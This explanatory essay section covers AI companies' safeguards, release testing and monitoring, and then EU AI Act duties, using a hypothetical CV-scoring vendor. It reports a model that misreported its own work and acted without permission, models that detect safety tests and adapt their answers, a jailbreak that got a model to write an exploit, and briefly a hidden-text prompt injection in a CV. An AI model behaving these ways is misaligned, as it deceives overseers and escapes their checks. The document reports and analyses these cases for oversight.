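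The restricted subjects are cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a rival model). The classifiers act as a guard, but like the critic in Google's Chrome browser, they are trained networks that engineers cannot verify as they would conventional software. A false alarm does less harm than it would in an aircraft or a robotaxi, because the user still gets an answer, though it may be weaker.

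Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes building a classifier by writing rules about which content to restrict, producing training examples from the rules, and training the classifier on those examples. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the cybersecurity classifiers block clearly dangerous requests, such as one for a chain of working exploits. They also block ambiguous ones, such as a request to find weaknesses in a program, which could come from a defender or an attacker.

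Anthropic also deliberately blocks a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless, so that a dangerous request has to look very innocent to get through. The margin was larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and in biology the classifier initially blocked almost every request.

### How often harmless requests are caught

At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. It did not publish the share of these sessions that were harmless, but it is probably high because serious misuse is rare. If the safeguards trigger in 40 of every 1,000 sessions and only one of the 1,000 involves real misuse, at least 39 of the 40 are false alarms.

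The average also hides large differences between users. Someone who writes marketing copy may never see a fallback, while a biologist could have seen one in nearly every session at launch.

In August 2026 Anthropic retrained the biology classifier, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Fable 5 could now answer most everyday questions about symptoms or laboratory results. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5. With the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic expected the cybersecurity safeguards to intervene about 60% less often in an average Claude Code session. Part of that reduction came from a policy change that allowed the model to look for software vulnerabilities, though not to write exploits for them, so the 60% does not measure how much better the classifiers had become at distinguishing harmless requests from dangerous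 ones.

Classifiers also miss some jailbreaks. Before Fable 5 launched, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that makes a model respond as if it had no safeguards. They found none, although AISI made progress towards one in a short initial test. Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower method that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one.

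The US government learned of this and imposed export controls on 12 June, three days after the release. The order barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the model returned on 1 July.

Anthropic found that much weaker models could write the same exploit, and it considered the bypass minor. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the method in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding.

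An Anthropic safeguard that restricted help with developing advanced language models at first gave users no notice. Anthropic estimated that it affected about 0.03% of traffic (Fortune, 2026), and later made it visible and apologised. Without a notice, a user who receives a poor answer cannot tell whether a safeguard or a fault caused it, and their complaint may send engineers looking for a bug that does not exist.

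### Did the promised changes work?

After the faults of 2025, Anthropic developed evaluations that were better at telling a working system from a broken one, and added a test for unexpected characters. In spring 2026 it had to explain another decline. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* again identifies three causes, this time in the products built around the model:

- On 4 March, Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code to make it faster. Users found it less intelligent, and the company reversed the decision on 7 April.
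- On 26 March, an update was supposed to delete old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour. Because of a bug, it kept deleting reasoning for the rest of the session, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April, a new instruction limited Claude to 25 words between actions and usually 100 words in a final answer. It made the model's coding worse, and Anthropic removed it four days later.

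Anthropic could immediately rule out its servers this time, which suggests that it had learned something from the earlier faults. As with those faults, the early complaints looked like normal variation, and neither the evaluations nor the company's own use of the product reproduced the problems at first. The last repair came 47 days after the first change, compared with 42 days in 2025 between the first fault and the end of the main repairs.

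The bug in the second change had passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's staff. Two unrelated experiments had hidden it inside the company. Several weeks of testing had shown no sign of harm from the word limit. One evaluation showed a 3% drop only when engineers removed the prompt's instructions line by line and used a broader set of evaluations.

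Anthropic now wants more of its staff to use exactly the version that customers have. It also plans to test every change to Claude Code's prompt on each model. Changes that might make the model less capable will run for a "soak period" before wider release and will be rolled out gradually. AI may also help with the reviews. Anthropic's newer model, Opus 4.7, found the bug when given the faulty code and the related files, but Opus 4.6 did not.

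OpenAI had promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality block a release, even if the evidence was only an impression. In September 2026 it cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It ‘Regressed’ on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) reports that the model was less honest about what it had and had not done, and more often went ahead without the user's permission. *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (CBS News, 2026) quotes the company's view that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

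In 2025 OpenAI used its measurements of deception mainly to track progress, so this is good evidence that its release decisions have changed. It is weaker evidence about flattery, which is harder to measure. Some users were still complaining about flattery in 2026, although a reporter's five informal tests for TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* did not support their complaints.

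A newer problem for all such tests is that a model may recognise them and give the answers that evaluators expect. OpenAI has found that its newer models can often recognise a test, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Bad behaviour in a test is still a good reason for a developer to hold a model back, but good behaviour is now weaker evidence of how the model will treat its users.

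## The EU AI Act: safeguards and monitoring as legal duties

OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves what to test before a release and what to monitor afterwards. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 makes such measures compulsory for some systems. Smuha points out in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* that regulators elsewhere have mostly issued ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations. The EU also started with guidelines, in 2019, before choosing binding rules.

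The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include safety components of certain regulated products, such as medical devices, and systems for uses that the Act lists. The listed uses include credit scoring, which would cover the imaginary bank, and software that sorts CVs, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. Cars and aircraft remain under their own EU safety laws, which are eventually to include the Act's requirements.

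The Commission justifies the Act partly by the difficulty of finding out why an AI system made a decision, and gives hiring as an example. Suppose a small French vendor sells software that scores job applications from 0 to 100. The employer, a logistics firm, buys it, and its recruiters normally read only applications that score 70 or more. One applicant scores 64 and hears nothing more. Under the Act, the vendor is the "provider" and the employer is the "deployer". The vendor first sells the software in January 2028, when the main duties for such systems will apply.

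### Before the sale

The vendor must first set up a risk management system. The current text in the European Commission's *Article 9* requires the vendor to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse. Before the sale, the vendor must also test the software against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" set in advance.

The vendor might decide that the software has to recommend women at least 90% as often as men. It tests the software on 1,000 comparable applications from each group, and the software recommends 280 women and 300 men:

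0.28 / 0.30 ≈ 0.93

The software passes, but the 95% confidence interval for the true ratio runs from about 0.81 to 1.07. If the measured ratio stayed at 0.93, the vendor would need about 14,000 applications from each group to show with 95% confidence that the true ratio is above 0.90. Article 9 does not prescribe a metric, a threshold or a sample size.

The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable". The article does not specify who makes this judgement, but for recruitment software the vendor does, because Article 43 lets it assess its own compliance without an outside inspector. Teichmann notes in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* that the Act sets no numerical limits for harms such as bias or loss of privacy.

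Technical standards are supposed to supply some of the missing detail. According to VDE, a German engineering association, the standard EN 18228 ranks safe design first among the ways to reduce risk, followed by protective measures and then information and training for users. Our vendor could remove photographs from applications before the network processes them, then send borderline cases to a recruiter, and only then rely on a warning in the manual. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the vendor is not allowed to sell the software.

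Article 11 requires technical documentation showing how the system meets the Act's requirements. The documentation covers the design, the data, the tests and the monitoring plan, and the vendor must keep it for ten years. An inspector can use it to link a requirement, such as equal treatment of women, to the test that checks it. As with the bank's network, this is only half of development traceability.

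The software must also be robust. The European Commission's *Article 15* says that developers "may" achieve this with redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, so a fallback is optional. As a fallback, the vendor could, for example, pass any CV in an unfamiliar language to a recruiter. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that robustness includes coping with distribution shifts, such as those caused by a hospital's new X-ray machine. The vendor might face a similar shift if applicants start writing their CVs with chatbots.

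A system's outputs can also affect the data it is later trained on. If the vendor retrains hiring software on the careers of people whom employers hired, the software will learn almost nothing about the people it screened out. Article 15 requires developers of systems that keep learning after the sale to eliminate such feedback loops or reduce them as far as possible. The article also requires protection against outsiders who try to manipulate the results. An applicant might try this by hiding an instruction in white text on a white page, a form of prompt injection.

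### What the log contains

The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires these records to help identify when the system may pose a risk or has changed substantially, help the vendor monitor it after the sale, and help the employer monitor its operation.

The article specifies the minimum contents of logs only for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognise faces in a crowd. These systems must record when each use starts and ends, which database they searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. For other systems, the appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record. The institute suggests recording, among other things, identifiers that link a model to the datasets used to build it.

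The vendor therefore has to work out the contents from the three purposes. A sensible entry for the rejected applicant might look like this:

| Recorded event | Entry | What it helps people find out |
|---|---|---|
| Time and version | 14 March 2028, 10:42, version 3.1 | whether a problem began with an update |
| Input | link to the stored application | whether the software received the complete text |
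| Output | score 64, threshold 70 | whether scores or rejection rates are changing |
| Warnings | none | whether a fallback should have taken over |
| Human action | no recruiter opened the application | whether people check the software's results |

This entry would probably satisfy Article 12, although it does not explain why the applicant scored 64 rather than 74. The article requires records of events, with a level of traceability appropriate to the system's purpose, but not records of what caused an output. The vendor can therefore fully meet the logging duty without solving the problem that the Commission cites to justify the Act.

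The log may also fail to reveal discrimination, because it need not contain an applicant's ethnicity or disability. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, lets vendors and employers process such sensitive data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends. Deletion protects applicants' privacy, but a later investigator may be unable to repeat the analysis.

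### After the sale

Articles 19 and 26 require the vendor and the employer to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, with a minimum of six months. Other laws can change this period, and data protection law discourages companies from keeping personal data longer than they need it. Six months is short for a hiring dispute. In France, people have five years from the discovery of discrimination to claim compensation, so an employer that deletes its logs after six months may destroy evidence that either side needs.

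The employer has to monitor the software in use and tell the vendor about problems. Article 72 requires the vendor to collect and analyse data on the software's performance throughout its life, following a written plan. The original *Chapter IX* required the Commission to issue a binding template for this plan by 2 February 2026. Under the 2026 amendment, the Commission instead has to publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the main duties begin for recruitment software. The plan itself is still compulsory. One of the EU's stated reasons for the change is to give companies more freedom to fit monitoring to their own organisation, but plans that differ between companies will be harder to compare.

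Even with a good plan, the employer cannot see how well the applicant with 64 points would have done the job, just as the bank cannot see whether the loans it refused would have been repaid. The Act does not require the employer to interview some low-scoring applicants at random to find out.

The vendor must report a "serious incident" to the authorities of the country where it happened. The term covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It also covers breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, which is the part most relevant to recruitment. The European Commission's *Article 73* gives these deadlines, counted from the day the vendor or, where applicable, the employer learns of the incident:

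| Incident | Latest report |
|---|---|
| Most serious incidents | 15 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| A widespread infringement, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |

The vendor must report as soon as it has established a causal link between the software and the incident, or a "reasonable likelihood" of one, without waiting for the deadline. This suits opaque systems because the duty applies even if the vendor cannot explain how the network works. If the details are still unclear, the vendor can send an incomplete report first. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* adds that in some sectors with their own reporting rules, the Act requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights.

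After reporting, the vendor must investigate without delay. During the investigation, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later search for causes until it has informed the authorities. If the vendor retrained version 3.1 at once and kept no copy, nobody could rerun the rejected application on that version with one detail changed. The vendor only has to inform the authorities, not wait for their permission, so the rule need not delay an urgent repair for long.

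All of this depends on somebody noticing the incident, and the 15-day reporting period does not start until they do. The vendor can recognise discrimination only by comparing many applicants.

### The right to an explanation

Article 86 gives the applicant a right to an explanation, which the logging rules do not. When an employer bases a decision on a high-risk system of this kind and the decision significantly affects her, she can demand that the employer, rather than the vendor, provide "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

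The employer might reply that software scored her application 64 for experience, qualifications and language skills, that the threshold was 70, and that no recruiter read the application. This would be important for her to know, since she may have assumed that a person turned her down. But the employer would have explained only the procedure, not what lowered her score. The article does not specify whether the "main elements" of a decision include such details.

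EU data protection law goes further for fully automated decisions. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about an Austrian credit check that people are entitled to learn which of their data a company used and how, and that giving them a complex formula is not enough. The court suggested that a company could explain how different data would have changed the result. If courts read Article 86 in the same way, the employer might have to tell the applicant that she would have scored 71 with one more year of experience.

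The employer needs the vendor's help and a working copy of version 3.1 to give that answer. Like the result of the bank's reruns, the answer would hold only for her application. Article 86 adds a duty to explain decisions, but it does not make a network easier to explain.

### When an update needs a new assessment

The vendor's assessment covers the version it first sold. Article 43 requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, defines this as a change that the vendor did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

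Three updates to the CV software show the difference:

- The vendor retrains the network every year, within limits that it described in the first assessment. It planned this change, so it does not need a new assessment.
- It repairs a fault in how the software reads PDF files. It did not plan the repair, but if the software still meets every requirement, no new assessment is necessary.
- It adds an analysis of video interviews. This changes the purpose of the software and requires a new assessment.

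The Act treats planned changes much as the FDA does when it accepts change plans for medical devices, and this encourages vendors to think about updates in advance.

The weak point is the vendor's judgement of whether an update affects compliance, because the vendor has to detect a regression before it can conclude that anything has changed. Suppose retraining lowers the true ratio between women and men to 0.85, below the vendor's own limit of 0.90. A test with 1,000 applications from each group would still have about a one in five chance of giving a result of 0.90 or better, in which case the vendor would record a successful planned update.

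### Later deadlines and missing standards

The main duties for high-risk AI systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but less than a month before that date the EU adopted the amendment that postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, including recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

One reason for the delay was the lack of harmonised standards, the technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. If a company follows one, the law presumes that it meets the requirements the standard covers. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the Commission asked for the standards in May 2023. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management for AI providers. The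 others were still in development, so a vendor preparing for 2027 had no harmonised standard for how to test a system or what to log.

The amendment postponed only part of the Act. The articles on monitoring, incidents and explanations are in a different chapter, which has applied since 2 August 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems in Digital Omnibus on AI* lists monitoring and incident reporting as in force from that date for AI in certain regulated products. The practical effect is doubtful, because the postponed rules include those that define which systems are high-risk. Article 111 also exempts high-risk systems already in use or on sale before the new dates, unless their design changes significantly afterwards.

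Under this exemption, if our vendor had sold a single copy in November 2027, it could go on selling the same model to new customers for years without meeting the high-risk duties, as long as the design stayed the same. Systems meant for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030. Vendors of other systems may hesitate to redesign an old one even after discovering a serious fault, because a significant change would bring all the duties into force at once.

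### Arguments over how strict the Act should be

Teichmann defends pre-sale controls proportionate to the risk. The Act bans a few uses, regulates high-risk ones and leaves most AI, such as spam filters, almost unregulated. Teichmann compares the Act's treatment of high-risk systems to a principle from industrial safety, under which a company must reduce a risk until reducing it further would cost grossly more than it was worth. Our vendor would have to pay for a larger bias test if it could afford one, but would not have to prove that its software never makes a mistake.

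This principle is a reasonable way to apply a law that cannot require zero risk, though the Act's text only partly supports it. Article 9 covers only risks that a developer can "reasonably" reduce, which fits the principle. But it also requires developers to reduce those risks as far as "technically feasible", and does not mention cost there. The principle is also easier to apply to injuries than to discrimination. Engineers can compare the price of a guard rail with the accidents it prevents, but Teichmann acknowledges that deciding how much bias is acceptable requires political and ethical judgement.

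The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo considers the demands on high-risk systems excessive. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she calls the amendment's changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has only bought itself time. Her description largely fits the CV software, whose vendor may use a simplified documentation form and design its own monitoring plan but must still manage risks, test, log, monitor and report. Makers of machinery gained more, because the EU moved their products to a separate set of rules. Whether the remaining duties are excessive depends on what they prevent, which no one can measure until they apply.

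Other critics find the Act too weak. In 2021, Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius objected that the draft Act would let standards bodies with little experience of fundamental rights write the real rules and let companies assess themselves. Karen Yeung and Nathalie Smuha have criticised the final law's reliance on self-assessment for similar reasons. Our vendor would lose money by finding fault with its software, yet it chooses the metric and the threshold, runs the test, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable and whether an update matters, and looks for incidents in its own data.

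Earlier cases support this criticism. University researchers measured how poorly Epic's sepsis model performed, and a school district's cameras recorded most of the known cases of Waymo cars passing school buses. Companies sometimes find and publish their own faults, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2025, but both had users who complained loudly, while rejected applicants rarely know enough to complain.

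The Act provides for some outside checks. Authorities can demand the vendor's documentation and, if necessary, its source code. Public bodies that enforce equality law can also obtain the documentation, but since the amendment they must request it through the market surveillance authority. If one company develops both a general-purpose model and the recruitment software built on it, the Commission's AI Office supervises the software. The office can order the company to explain the system and preserve data, which would help save evidence that might otherwise disappear after six months. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* puts the maximum fine for most breaches at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

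Article 26 requires the employer to tell the applicant that it uses such a system, and she can then ask for an explanation or complain to the authority. But she sees only her own score. To find out whether the software treats people like her unfairly, an authority would have to ask for thousands of scores, and it has little reason to do so until somebody gives it grounds for suspicion.
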